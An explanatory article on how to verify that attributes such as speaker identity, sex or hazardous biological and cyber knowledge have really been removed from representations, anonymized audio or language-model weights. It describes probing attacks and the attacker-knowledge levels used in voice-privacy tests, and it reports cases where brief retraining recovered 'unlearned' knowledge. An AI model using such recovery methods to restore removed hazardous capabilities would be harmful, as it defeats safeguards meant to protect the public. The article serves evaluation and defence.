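# Verifying that unwanted attributes have been removed from learned representations

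## What it means to remove an attribute from a representation

A trained neural network turns each input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a speech recording, into lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Researchers call such a list a representation, or a vector. It usually carries more information than the task needs. A network that transcribes speech may keep traces of who was speaking, and one that sorts job applications may keep traces of each applicant's sex. An attribute is any such property that someone wants removed. The term also covers a body of knowledge, such as the biology that would help someone build a weapon, when a developer wants to remove it from the network itself. Developers who say they have removed an attribute usually point to an attack that failed to recover it. The attack may have failed because the attribute is gone or because the attack was weak.

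A representation can encode attributes that the network was not trained to predict. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to tell men from women, using 74,000 photographs of 500 people, and it reached 98.77% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier on the vectors from the network's last layer before the output. This classifier identified the person correctly 33.65% of the time, compared with 1.42% for guessing. From a similar network trained on another collection of faces, they predicted race with 62.18% accuracy, compared with 42.52% for guessing, although race and sex were almost uncorrelated in that collection. The accuracy barely changed when the network's training data contained faces of only one race.

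Song and Shmatikov found that general features form in the lower layers even when the objective is simple, and conjectured that this is due to the complexity of the training data. Some information beyond what the objective requires is present even without training, because a vector computed from an input keeps whatever information the computation does not destroy. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites several studies in which classifiers decoded significant information from networks with random weights.

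### Three practices

Speaker anonymization turns a recording into a new one with the same words in a different voice. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2024 round of a competition that has run since 2020. Entrants in that round also had to preserve the speaker's emotional state. Most entries split a recording into separate encodings of the words, the pitch and the speaker, replaced the speaker's encoding with a substitute, and synthesized new audio from the result. One of the organizers' baseline systems builds the substitute by averaging 100 speaker vectors, drawn at random from the 200 most distant ones in a pool of other people. In practice, the encoding of the words still contains some speaker information, and two other baselines deliberately coarsen it to reduce this. The organizers use a speech recognizer, whose word error rate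 should stay low, to check that the words are preserved, and an emotion recognizer to check the emotional state. These systems change only the voice, so someone who says their own name in an anonymized recording still reveals it.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) defines concept erasure for vectors x₁, …, x_N, each with a label y. The developer looks for a function r that maps each vector to a new one, such that r(x₁), …, r(x_N) no longer predict the labels while each r(x) keeps as much as possible of the other information in x. The paper's running example is sex in word vectors, where words lean measurably towards "male" or "female". The method changes the vectors but not the network that produced them, typically by removing the few directions along which vectors with different labels differ. The developer then releases the cleaned vectors or a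 system that runs on them. The vectors must retain enough information for a classifier built on them to still do its job.

Unlearning changes a network's weights, the numbers set by training. The developer names a forget set, the data whose effect should be removed, and a retain set, the data whose effect should stay, and then releases the altered model or sells access to it. The model must keep its general ability and what it learned from the retain set. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three aims that are all called unlearning. Exact unlearning aims for a model equivalent to one trained on the retain set alone. Approximate unlearning aims to limit the statistical influence of the forgotten data. Heuristic unlearning, common in work on hazardous knowledge, aims for a model that refuses to produce the forbidden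 content, which is a much weaker goal than removing that content from the model.

Although audio and weights are not strictly representations, the term can cover them as well as vectors, because anonymized audio is rebuilt from representations and weights produce them. A recipient can also copy all three and attack them for as long as they like, and nobody can recall them.

### Two attackers and one score

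The standard attacker in concept erasure is a probe, a classifier trained to predict the attribute from the representation. The evaluator freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it, and stores each resulting vector h with its label. A linear probe computes Wh + b, a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each possible label, and training adjusts W and b to fit the labels. A nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers, so it can detect patterns that no weighted sum captures. The evaluator then scores the probe on held-out examples and compares the score with a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If 90% of the people in a dataset are men, a probe can reach 90% accuracy at predicting sex by always guessing male. Belinkov stresses that the score depends on the choice of probe and its training data as well as on the representation.

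Speaker anonymization uses a speaker-verification system, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. In the 2024 challenge this was a network trained on about 104,000 utterances by 921 speakers to give similar vectors to recordings of one person and dissimilar vectors to recordings of different people. The attacker holds enrollment utterances, recordings of a speaker whose identity it knows. It computes a vector for each and averages them. It does the same for a trial utterance, the anonymized recording whose speaker it wants to identify, and takes the cosine similarity of the two results, a number close to 1 when two vectors point the same way. Above some threshold, it declares a match. (Attackers differ in how much they know about the anonymizer; the one in the challenge owns a copy of it and trains on its output.)

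An attacker that judges whether two recordings share a speaker can miss a same-speaker pair or wrongly accept a different-speaker pair. A stricter threshold increases the first kind of error and reduces the second. The equal error rate, or EER, is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. For example, if the attacker misses 30 of 100 same-speaker pairs and wrongly accepts 300 of 1,000 different-speaker pairs at one threshold, both rates are 30%, so the EER is 30%. The EER is 0% for an attacker that separates the pairs perfectly and 50% for one that guesses at random. A lower EER means a stronger attack, so an anonymizer is meant to produce a high one. Because the EER averages over pairs, it can be high even when one speaker is badly exposed.

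*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, reports an EER of 3.91% on unprocessed English recordings. A baseline that only shifts the resonances of the voice by signal processing raises the EER to 4.71%, which is hardly any protection, and increases the speech recognizer's word error rate from 1.84% to 9.96%. The most protective English baseline, a neural one, reaches an EER of 21.28% with a word error rate of 4.44%. But it also reduces the emotion recognizer's average recall from 71.06% to 38.25%, where chance is 25%.

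### Why success and failure weigh differently

If a probe predicts an attribute well above chance on fresh examples, the representation must carry information about that attribute, because the probe had no other input. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the attribute is absent. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), which covers tests of whether supposedly anonymous data can be traced back to people, lists the possible reasons for a failure: there may be little leakage, the attack may be too weak, or the test may miss the leakage for some other reason, such as examining too few records or reporting only an average. The paper also quotes an opinion on AI models from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, that success in withstanding known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to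 those attacks".

A successful attack can also mislead. Brännvall and colleagues add that the success must not come from chance or a biased test, and in unlearning, an attack that trains the model further may teach it the answer. An evaluator can check a particular experiment for these faults. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the evaluator would have to rule out that any untried attack would succeed.

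The mathematical form of the point is that an attack gives a lower bound on leakage. Leakage here is the information that the representation h holds about the attribute z, which statisticians measure as the mutual information I(z; h). It equals H(z) − H(z | h), the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the representation minus the uncertainty left afterwards. No probe can push its average prediction loss L, measured in bits, below the uncertainty that is really left, so

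I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − L.

Suppose an attribute has two equally common values, so its uncertainty is 1 bit before probing. A probe with a loss of 0.8 bits shows that at least 0.2 bits have leaked, and a better probe with a loss of 0.5 bits raises that lower bound to 0.5 bits. A probe that does no better than guessing has a loss of 1 bit and gives a lower bound of zero, which was already known without a test. With a finite test set, the loss L is an estimate, so the lower bound has a margin of error. A measured EER is an upper bound on the EER of the best possible attacker, because a stronger attacker has a lower EER. If the measured value is 30%, the best attacker's EER is at most 30% and may be far lower, in which case the protection is much weaker than measured.

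A probe's accuracy gives a lower bound on how well an attribute can be recovered from a representation, and a stronger attack can raise that bound. Song and Shmatikov showed this with face images. When they retrained their network with a penalty meant to censor identity, the accuracy of their ordinary probe fell from 33.65% to 10.61%. They then trained a separate network to recognize identity, learned a transformation from the censored vectors towards that network's vectors, and ran the attack on the transformed vectors. Accuracy rose to 16.40%, although the censoring was the same in both tests.

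The same asymmetry holds between attackers with different access, and *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (2026) gives a short proof. If one attacker sees everything another sees and more, with the same computing budget, it can ignore the extra information and run the weaker attacker's procedure. It can therefore achieve any breach the weaker attacker can. But the failure of an attack with narrow access puts no useful limit on what wider access would yield.

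An upper bound on leakage has to come from something other than attacks. The best-known source is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a stated number, the privacy budget, caps how much any one person's data can change the output. Evaluators attack these systems too, and *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that such audits yield an empirical lower bound on the budget, so the true value lies between what the attack found and what the proof allows. Most removal claims have no such proof. Most speech anonymization methods, for example, depend on simulated attacks alone, according to *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation* (Šterns, Bäckstrom and colleagues, 2026).

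They conclude that a privacy score depends on the dataset and the attacker as well as the defence, so it is not a fixed property of the defence. They warn that high error rates often come from an under-trained attacker or mismatched data and are then mistaken for strong anonymization. Researchers in the field usually speak more loosely. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026), for instance, equates an EER of 50% with perfect anonymization. That holds only for the attacker that was tested, since a different attacker might achieve a lower EER.

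### Removed, hidden and unused

When an attack fails, the attribute may have been removed, hidden or left unused. A name on a paper form can illustrate the difference. If a clerk cuts the name out and burns the strip, it is removed. If the clerk scans the form and puts a black rectangle over the name in the PDF, it is hidden, because it doesn't show on the screen but anyone can still copy the text underneath. If the clerk leaves the name visible but the official who decides the case never reads that line, it is unused.

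An attribute is completely removed from a representation when the two are statistically independent. The vectors then have the same distribution for every value of the attribute, and the mutual information between vectors and attribute, I(z; h), is zero. Song and Shmatikov note that independence is intractable to measure in practice, so developers settle for weaker substitutes. The corresponding ideal for unlearning is exact unlearning, which produces a model no different from one that never saw the forget set.

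An evaluator can mistake a hidden attribute for a removed one. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Łucki and others on a language model that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biology. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.4% on multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. Afterward it scored 29.9%, and a tester who stopped there would have reported success. After brief further training on five samples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%. Five samples of other material are unlikely to have taught it that much of the subject, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights but blocked from affecting the answers.

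An unused attribute is one that the representation carries but the rest of the network ignores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of neural networks, mentions information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. A probe will still detect this information, even though it does not affect the model's output. Researchers can test whether the model uses an attribute by deleting the direction in which a probe finds it and watching whether the output changes, a technique known as amnesic probing. A large change shows that the model relied on the attribute, provided the deletion removed nothing else. An unchanged output is only weak evidence that the attribute was unused, Barez and colleagues caution, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the same output in another way.

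Whether an unused attribute matters depends on who receives the representation. If a bank only wants its own lending model to ignore sex, it may be enough that the model does so. That is not enough for a hospital that publishes patient vectors, because it cannot control what others will train on them. Song and Shmatikov attached new classifiers to the inner layers of networks built for harmless tasks and, with a small amount of extra data, adapted those networks to recognize sensitive attributes.

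## Stating the claim and the attacker before testing

An experiment cannot refute the statement "we removed the speaker's identity" until the developer specifies what the recipient gets, who might try to recover the identity, and what result would count as recovery. Developers also use such statements to make four different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

### Four claims

- Independence: the artifact h and the attribute z are statistically independent, so I(z; h) = 0.
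- Resistance: no attacker of a stated class, such as all linear probes, can recover the attribute.
- Non-expression: the model no longer shows the attribute in ordinary use. For example, it stops answering questions about a certain virus.
- Equivalence: nobody can tell the model from a reference model, one that the developer trained without the forget set.

Any successful attack refutes a claim of independence, but it refutes a claim of resistance only if the attacker belongs to the stated class, and a claim of non-expression only if the attack uses an ordinary input. Any test that distinguishes the unlearned model from the reference model refutes a claim of equivalence, even if the unlearned model contains less of the unwanted information.

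Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, give resistance a precise form. Let V be the class of predictors that the attacker may use. H_V(Z) is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can reach without seeing the vector X, and H_V(Z | X) is the lowest it can reach with the vector. The difference is the V-information:

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X).

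The vectors are guarded against V if their V-information about the attribute is at most ε, a small number the developer chooses. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information, so being guarded with ε = 0 means that the vectors and the attribute are independent.

### Which claims imply which

Independence protects against every class of attacker that works from the artifact alone, because no computation on h can add information about z. For the same reason, a model that computes its output only from h cannot express the attribute. This protection can fail when the attacker has other information. Suppose z is a bit, and the developer secretly tosses a fair coin k to decide whether to flip it before release. The released bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever z is, so it is independent of z, but anyone who learns k can recover z with certainty. The claim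 therefore has to hold given the attacker's side information s, which means I(z; h | s) = 0.

A representation that resists one class of attackers may still depend on the attribute. For example, a representation might consist of four equally large clusters of vectors at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), where the attribute z is whether the two coordinates have the same sign. The linear probe that minimizes log loss predicts 50% everywhere, but multiplying the coordinates gives z exactly.

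Resistance also does not imply non-expression. Ravfogel and colleagues use an arrangement of this kind to show that a four-class linear classifier can sort the vectors by corner, so its predicted labels reveal z. They prove that a two-class classifier cannot leak a guarded attribute, but only for a simplified family of models whose predicted probabilities take two fixed values. A resistance claim also has to specify the score as well as the attackers. In the four-cluster example, no linear probe beats guessing on log loss, but a straight line that cuts off one corner gets z right for 75% of the vectors.

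Showing that a model does not express an attribute implies very little about what an attacker with the weights can do. The language model that regained most of its biology score after training on five unrelated samples is one counterexample. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner one in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the outputs nearly matched. Finally, they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model learned Korean much faster. A randomly initialized model that had learned to imitate the same outputs was about as slow as the English-only model, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what remained in its weights. The models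 had only 100 million parameters, but one counterexample is enough to show that non-expression does not guarantee resistance to retraining. To claim that two models have equivalent outputs is therefore much weaker than to claim that they have equivalent weights, and a developer should specify which they mean.

Equivalence to a reference model, even of weights, does not imply that the knowledge is absent. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small language model, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors. Its accuracy then rose significantly on questions about other fictitious authors it had never encountered, because the question set contained patterns that carried over. A reference model can likewise answer some questions about a forget set that it never saw. Equivalence of weights does establish that the weights are independent of a different attribute, which is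 whether the model was ever trained on the forget set.

The reverse implication also fails. If a developer sets every weight to zero, the model neither holds nor expresses hazardous knowledge, but anyone can distinguish it from a model trained on the retain set.

An equivalence claim must also say which data the reference model lacks. Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning for privacy divides the actual training data into a forget set and a retain set. Unlearning a capability uses curated examples of the subject, which need not come from the training data. The reference model for capability unlearning is trained on nothing directly related to the capability, which excludes far more data than leaving out a list of documents.

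Independence is hard to state for a body of knowledge because facts such as the structure of a virus do not vary, so there are no different values to compare. An evaluator can create varying values by making up random facts, training a model on them and then making it unlearn them. For real hazardous knowledge, resistance and equivalence are easier to state.

### The fields of a threat model

A resistance claim is only as clear as its description of the attacker. *Scenario of Use Scheme* (Rahman, Larson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard form for medical speech that describes the attacker by objective, opportunity and additional resources. It also describes the protector, whose objective covers both what to hide and what to keep. Nothing in the form is specific to speech, but for vectors and language models it helps to split opportunity into access and knowledge, which gives four fields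 for the attacker: objective, access, knowledge and additional resources.

The attacker's goal, meaning what they want to learn, determines the test. Šterns and colleagues note that comparing an anonymized recording with ordinary speech tests whether someone could link it to a known source, such as a public social media account. Comparing anonymized recordings only with each other tests whether someone could pick out everything that one person said in the dataset.

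An attacker's access can mean querying a hosted model, having a fixed set of outputs such as published audio, reading internal activations, or having the weights. An attacker with the weights can get everything the other kinds of access provide and can also retrain the model.

The attacker's knowledge of the removal method can range from being unaware of it to knowing its exact parameters. The attacker's resources are data, computing power and side information, which is anything the attacker knows about the people or the subject from other sources.

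In *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy*, Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues (2026) use the three-part form to describe attackers who know roughly where speakers live. The objective is to find a condition that fits exactly one person, without necessarily naming that person. The opportunity is a set of anonymized recordings, each paired with the speaker's area of residence at one of three levels of detail and, in some tests, household size. As resources, one attacker has a speaker-recognition network trained on ordinary speech, and the other has one trained on the output of the same anonymizer. No public dataset pairs voices with such details, so the researchers assigned 22,024 real speakers to made-up locations that match census figures for Rutland, an English county. The side information made speakers easier to isolate, especially when the recordings were short.

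Here the attacker's knowledge of the anonymizer appears under resources, while Rahman and colleagues put it under opportunity. The difference is harmless in a paper that states everything explicitly, but it is another reason to give knowledge its own field.

Filling in the fields can reveal how narrow a result is. In an example of their own, Rahman and colleagues altered recordings to hide speakers' sex while keeping them useful for detecting Parkinson's disease. A classifier's accuracy at recognizing sex fell from 87.66% to 57.50% because it labelled almost every altered voice female. Their specification states that the protector had a copy of this classifier and used it to compute the alterations. The result therefore supports a claim of resistance to one known classifier, but gives little reason to expect resistance to a classifier retrained on altered recordings.

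### What a release makes permanent

The released artifact determines the minimum access that real attackers have, whichever attacker the developer chooses to simulate. If the developer offers only a hosted service, it can log queries, limit them, or withdraw the model after someone finds a new attack. It can do none of this once it has published audio, vectors or weights. If a developer publishes weights but considers only attacks that use queries, its claim covers an attacker with less access than any actual recipient has.

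Attackers also improve after the release. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) defines a system's level of privacy as the lowest error rate among all attackers. For a published recording, "all" includes attackers that nobody has built yet. No test can cover them, so the claim needs a date, and the developer needs a reason to think the margin will last. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing hacking ability of open models.

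Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, is a recent example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed this further training was steadily improving the model's ability to exploit software flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in two later stages of training, removed the material from both, and kept the general coding tasks.

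Moonshot then ran an internal benchmark on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must get the program to run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the filtered version solved 81.0%. Moonshot released the filtered version's weights on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face.

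The 81% result bears directly on non-expression and refutes any claim that the model no longer shows the ability. For resistance, it sets a lower bound on what an attacker with the weights can do. Such an attacker might do better after training the model on the kind of material that Moonshot left out, but the benchmark did not measure that. For equivalence, the filtered model is nearly its own reference model for the omitted material if the filter caught everything. It still solves most of the tasks, as one would expect if general coding skill is enough for them. But Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, and Kimi K3 already solved 33.3% of the tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The result does not bear on independence.

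Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It did not claim to have removed the ability. The aim is comparative, so the benchmark can test it. Constantin gives a score of 85.7% for a rival open model from DeepSeek, between the scores of the two versions of K3.1 Pro. By that comparison, the unfiltered model would have extended the frontier for open models, while the released version did not.

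### Information that has to stay

Sometimes the developer must keep something that itself reveals the attribute, as when the words of a recording identify the speaker. Let w be the words and h the recording. Since anyone can work out w from h, the leakage splits exactly into two parts:

I(z; h) = I(z; w) + I(z; h | w).

The term I(z; w) measures how much a transcript alone would reveal about the speaker. No anonymizer can reduce it without changing the words, so full independence is impossible if the words identify the speaker. The voice adds further information, measured by I(z; h | w), which a good anonymizer brings close to zero.

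If an attacker can identify speakers from their words, an anonymizer has failed under the claim "nobody can tell who is speaking in these files", but not under the narrower claim "the anonymizer removes the speaker's voice". The first claim is the one that matters to the people recorded, so a developer who publishes recordings should count such identification as failure and let the attacker use the words in testing.

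The same applies to attributes that an anonymizer preserves on purpose or fails to hide. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026) described 72 celebrities by sex, age group, accent and profession, and 38.9% of them had a combination that nobody else in the group shared. The share would probably be lower in a larger group, but an attacker can add more attributes, such as emotional state.

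When the claim allows a representation to keep information that also predicts the erased attribute, the baseline for a probe is the accuracy achievable from that information alone. Suppose a developer erases sex from vectors of nurses' and surgeons' biographies but must keep occupation. If the two groups are equally large, 80% of the nurses are women and 80% of the surgeons are men, then occupation alone predicts sex with 80% accuracy. A probe's accuracy must exceed 80%, rather than the 50% expected by chance, to show that the vectors reveal more about sex than occupation does.

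Thiombiano and colleagues make the corresponding correction for location. They set the attacker's threshold so that one of the n speakers in an area should match on average, then compute the probability that chance alone would produce exactly one match, (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). This probability is 100% for one speaker, whom the location has already isolated, 50% for two, and about 37% for many. They attribute only isolation above this level to the voice.

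### Three specifications

The speech column below follows the attack model in *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024), except that the attacker may also use the words. The other two cases are hypothetical, and all the numerical limits are illustrative. The test in the unlearning column is the hardest to carry out because it needs a reference model, and producing one by filtering the whole training set is rarely practical for a large model.

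| | Speaker anonymization | Concept erasure | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released artifact | Anonymized recordings | Vectors of short biographies | Weights of a language model |
| Attribute | Speaker's identity | Subject's sex | Knowledge useful for biological weapons |
| Claim | Resistance | Resistance | Resistance, compared with a reference model |
| Attacker's goal | Link a recording to a known speaker | Predict sex from a vector | Get correct answers about the removed subject |
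| Access | The recordings | The vectors | The weights, including further training |
| Knowledge | Has a copy of the anonymizer | Knows the erasure method and its parameters | Knows the unlearning method and the subject |
| Resources | Several enrollment utterances per speaker; training speech passed through the anonymizer | 100,000 labelled erased vectors; probes with up to two hidden layers; each subject's occupation | 1,000 public documents; 500 training steps at each of several learning rates |
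| Must survive | Words and emotional state | Occupation | General biology and general ability |
| Kept information that reveals the attribute | Counts as failure | Does not count: the baseline is a probe that sees only the occupation | Does not count: the baseline is the reference model after the same training |
| Result that refutes the claim | EER below 40% | Loss more than 0.01 bits below the baseline | Test score more than 3 percentage points above the baseline |

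## Setting how much the attacker knows

Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Voice Conversion-Based Privacy Protection Against Informed Attackers*, objected that all earlier studies of speech anonymization had assumed an attacker who did not know the recordings had been processed. Protection tested only against such an attacker might depend entirely on keeping the method secret. Security researchers call this security by obscurity and have long rejected it. An attacker can learn the method by inspecting the code on a user's device or in an open-source release.

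The accepted alternative is Kerckhoffs's principle, which the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed in 1883 and which holds that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. The owner can easily change a key, but not a design that is already in thousands of devices. An anonymizer has something like a key if it makes random choices, such as which voice to substitute for the speaker's own. To follow the principle, an evaluator gives the attacker the anonymizer and withholds only those choices. The analogy is loose because a cipher must let the key holder recover the message. Nobody needs to reverse an anonymized recording, so ideally the anonymization would resist even an attacker who knows the random choices.

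### Four levels

Speech researchers grade an attacker by what it does with two sets of recordings: enrollment recordings of known speakers, and recordings of other people used to train the attacker's network.

| Level | Enrollment recordings | Training recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Original | Original |
| Lazy-informed | Anonymized, with the attacker's own random choices | Original |
| Semi-informed | Anonymized, with the attacker's own random choices | Anonymized, with the attacker's own random choices |
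| Informed | Anonymized, with the exact choices used for the trial recordings | Anonymized in the same way |

The lazy-informed and semi-informed attackers know the same things, but the semi-informed one does more work, so AIhub's *protecting user privacy with voice conversion* (2021) describes the levels as reflecting effort as well as knowledge. Semi-informed and informed attackers are both adapted attackers, meaning they retrain on data that went through the same removal process as the data they attack.

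Terms vary between papers. *Design Choices for X-vector Based Speaker Anonymization* (Srivastava, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2020) uses "Semi-Ignorant" for what later papers call lazy-informed. The 2019 paper has no such level because attackers of this kind did much worse than retrained ones in preliminary tests. Champion (2023), in *Anonymizing Speech*, borrows terms from software testing, calling the ignorant attacker black-box, the lazy-informed and semi-informed attackers gray-box, and the informed attacker white-box. Here "white-box" means knowing the random choices, while in work on attacking neural networks it usually means having the weights. Checking what an attacker did with its two sets of recordings is safer than relying on its name.

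### Knowledge is not success

Srivastava and colleagues ran their 2019 experiment on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, using 438 enrollment utterances and 1,496 trial utterances from the same 29 speakers. They compared three voice-conversion methods. Two shift the frequencies of the voice. The third, based on disentanglement, is a neural network that encodes the words and the speaker separately, then rebuilds the speech with another person's speaker encoding. They also compared three ways of choosing the target voice: one target for everyone, one fixed target per speaker, and a new random target for each utterance.

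In tests of the disentanglement method, attackers that compared x-vectors, a kind of speaker vector produced by a neural network, had an EER of 4.31% on untouched speech.

| Attacker | One target for everyone | Fixed target per speaker | Random target per utterance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 27.68% | 32.20% | 30.59% |
| Semi-informed | 13.64% | 43.03% | 5.42% |
| Informed | 4.71% | 0.20% | 5.52% |

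With random targets, an evaluator who tested only the ignorant attacker would have reported an EER seven times that of untouched speech. The semi-informed attacker brought it almost all the way back down, and knowing the exact targets gave no further advantage. The conversion had also ruined the words. A speech recognizer trained on the converted speech had a word error rate of 115.1%, compared with 9.4% on untouched speech. (The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.)

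With a fixed target per speaker, the semi-informed attacker did worse than the ignorant one, although it knew more. Retraining on voices with fixed targets had apparently made its network rely on the wrong cues. The reversal occurred only in this setting. When Srivastava and colleagues used i-vectors, an older statistical kind of speaker vector, the semi-informed attacker did better, with an EER of 43.93% compared with 47.74% for the ignorant one.

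The EER therefore measures how well one implementation used the information available at the attacker's level. Since a better-informed attacker can fall back on a simpler attack, an evaluator should also test the weaker levels and report the lowest EER across all of them. By this rule, the measured EER for fixed targets against an attacker who has the anonymizer is 32.20%, not 43.03%. Even that may be too high, because finding the best attacker of a given type is hard, as noted in the 2019 paper.

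The informed attacker's 0.20% is far below the 4.31% for untouched speech, so traces of the original voices can't account for all of it. This attacker converts each enrolled speaker to the same target voice that the speaker has in the trial recordings, so the target voice itself probably identifies the speaker. Even a converter that removed every trace of the original voice would fail this test. When all speakers shared one target voice, that voice couldn't identify anyone, yet the informed attacker still reached 4.71%. This result is much better evidence that information about the original speakers survived the conversion.

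### How the semi-informed attacker became standard

The official tests in the first VoicePrivacy Challenge, in 2020, used the ignorant and lazy-informed attackers. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports an average EER of 3.29% on the original recordings. Several anonymizers raised the ignorant attacker's EER above 50%, which would normally count as complete success. Every system protected less well against the lazy-informed attacker, and the best reached an EER of only 37.79%.

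An entry labelled K2 had the third-highest EER against the ignorant attacker but gave almost no protection against the lazy-informed attacker, where its EER was 3.75%. K2's output sounded very different from the original voices, so direct comparison with original recordings failed. But K2 built its substitute voices from the small evaluation set instead of a large pool of other people, and speakers mostly remained distinguishable from each other. The ranking of systems more generally also depended on the attacker, and no system beat the main baseline against both.

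After the challenge, the organizers added the semi-informed attacker. They retrained the speaker-verification network on the output of six anonymizers, and the EER fell substantially for all six. The 2022 challenge used only this attacker. In *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2022) justify the choice by calling this attacker the strongest attack model known and therefore the most reliable for assessing privacy. They also had the attacker anonymize each training utterance separately because this lowered the EER, even though each speaker in the trial recordings kept one substitute voice.

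The 2024 challenge kept the semi-informed attacker and required anonymizers to treat each utterance independently. The 2026 challenge keeps the same level of knowledge, but Miao and colleagues describe a stronger network already trained on a large amount of voice-converted speech.

The semi-informed attacker is the "strongest known" only if we exclude the informed attacker, which the 2019 paper had already defined and tested. The other reason for choosing the semi-informed attacker is that it is realistic. Champion argues that people should anonymize their speech before sharing it, so the anonymizer has to be public and an attacker can run it too, but the random choices can stay on the user's device. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) likewise gives attackers the anonymizer but not the random numbers used for each utterance.

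The lazy-informed attacker takes less compute than the semi-informed one because it skips retraining, but it can't replace it. Champion cites an anonymizer by Mawalim and others that stretches or compresses the audio in time. Its EER was about 44% against both the ignorant and the lazy-informed attacker, but 16% against the semi-informed one. K2 shows that an evaluation can miss a failure when the attacker doesn't anonymize the enrollment recordings, and this case shows that it can also miss one when the attacker doesn't retrain. In *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026), retraining also raised the probability that the attacker ranked the true speaker first among the candidates.

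### Whether to test the informed attacker

Champion gives two arguments for testing against an attacker with full knowledge. Such a test finds the most weaknesses, and it takes the point of view of the designer, who knows the system's limits best. It also makes improvements easier to interpret. If a new anonymizer raises the EER of a fully adapted attacker, the increase is due to the anonymizer, whereas a higher EER for a weaker attacker may only mean that the attacker adapted badly.

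The random choices may also be less secret than the semi-informed level assumes. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* allows an anonymizer to give every utterance the same substitute voice. That system makes no random choice of voice, so an attacker with a copy of it is already informed. Researchers often fix the starting value, or seed, of their random number generator so others can repeat their results, as Srivastava, Tomashenko and colleagues did in 2020. If a developer processed a real release with a published seed, a recipient might be able to reproduce every choice.

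The main objection is that the informed attacker is unrealistic. The same 2020 paper leaves it out for this reason, and Champion, despite arguing for it, concedes that knowing the exact target of every utterance is impractical. The organizers of the 2020 challenge considered the case "of little practical interest", because earlier work had shown that such an attacker identifies speakers as well as without anonymization. They instead required users to pick a new random voice for each conversation. White-box testing also takes more resources and expertise, and with a fixed target per speaker, it may measure only how well the target voices identify the speakers assigned to them.

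*Evaluating X-vector-based Speaker Anonymization under White-box Assessment* (2021) proposes a test in which the evaluator converts every speaker to the same target voice. The attacker has complete knowledge, but the target gives no clue about who is speaking, so the test isolates the speaker information that the conversion leaves behind. However, the tested system differs slightly from one released with random targets.

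On balance, the informed attacker is more useful for diagnosis than as the main test. The gap between its EER and the semi-informed attacker's indicates how much of the protection depends on choices the attacker doesn't know. When the gap is large, as with the fixed targets of 2019, the developer has to keep those choices secret or delete them after processing.

### The levels in concept erasure

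Concept erasure and unlearning have no standard scale of attacker knowledge, so any adaptation of the speech levels is a proposal. In concept erasure, the counterpart of the ignorant attacker is a probe trained on original vectors and tested on erased ones. If this probe fails, that is very weak evidence that the attribute is gone. Suppose a developer "erases" sex by applying the same random rotation to every vector. The accuracy of a probe trained on the original vectors would probably drop to chance, although the rotation destroys no information and anyone who knows it can undo it.

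A probe retrained on erased vectors is the counterpart of the semi-informed attacker in speech. It would learn the rotated pattern as easily as the original one. The speech attacker needs a copy of the anonymizer, but the probe needs only labelled erased vectors, which a recipient may be able to get without knowing anything about the erasure method. For instance, someone who receives vectors of biographies could recognize some of the subjects and label their vectors by sex.

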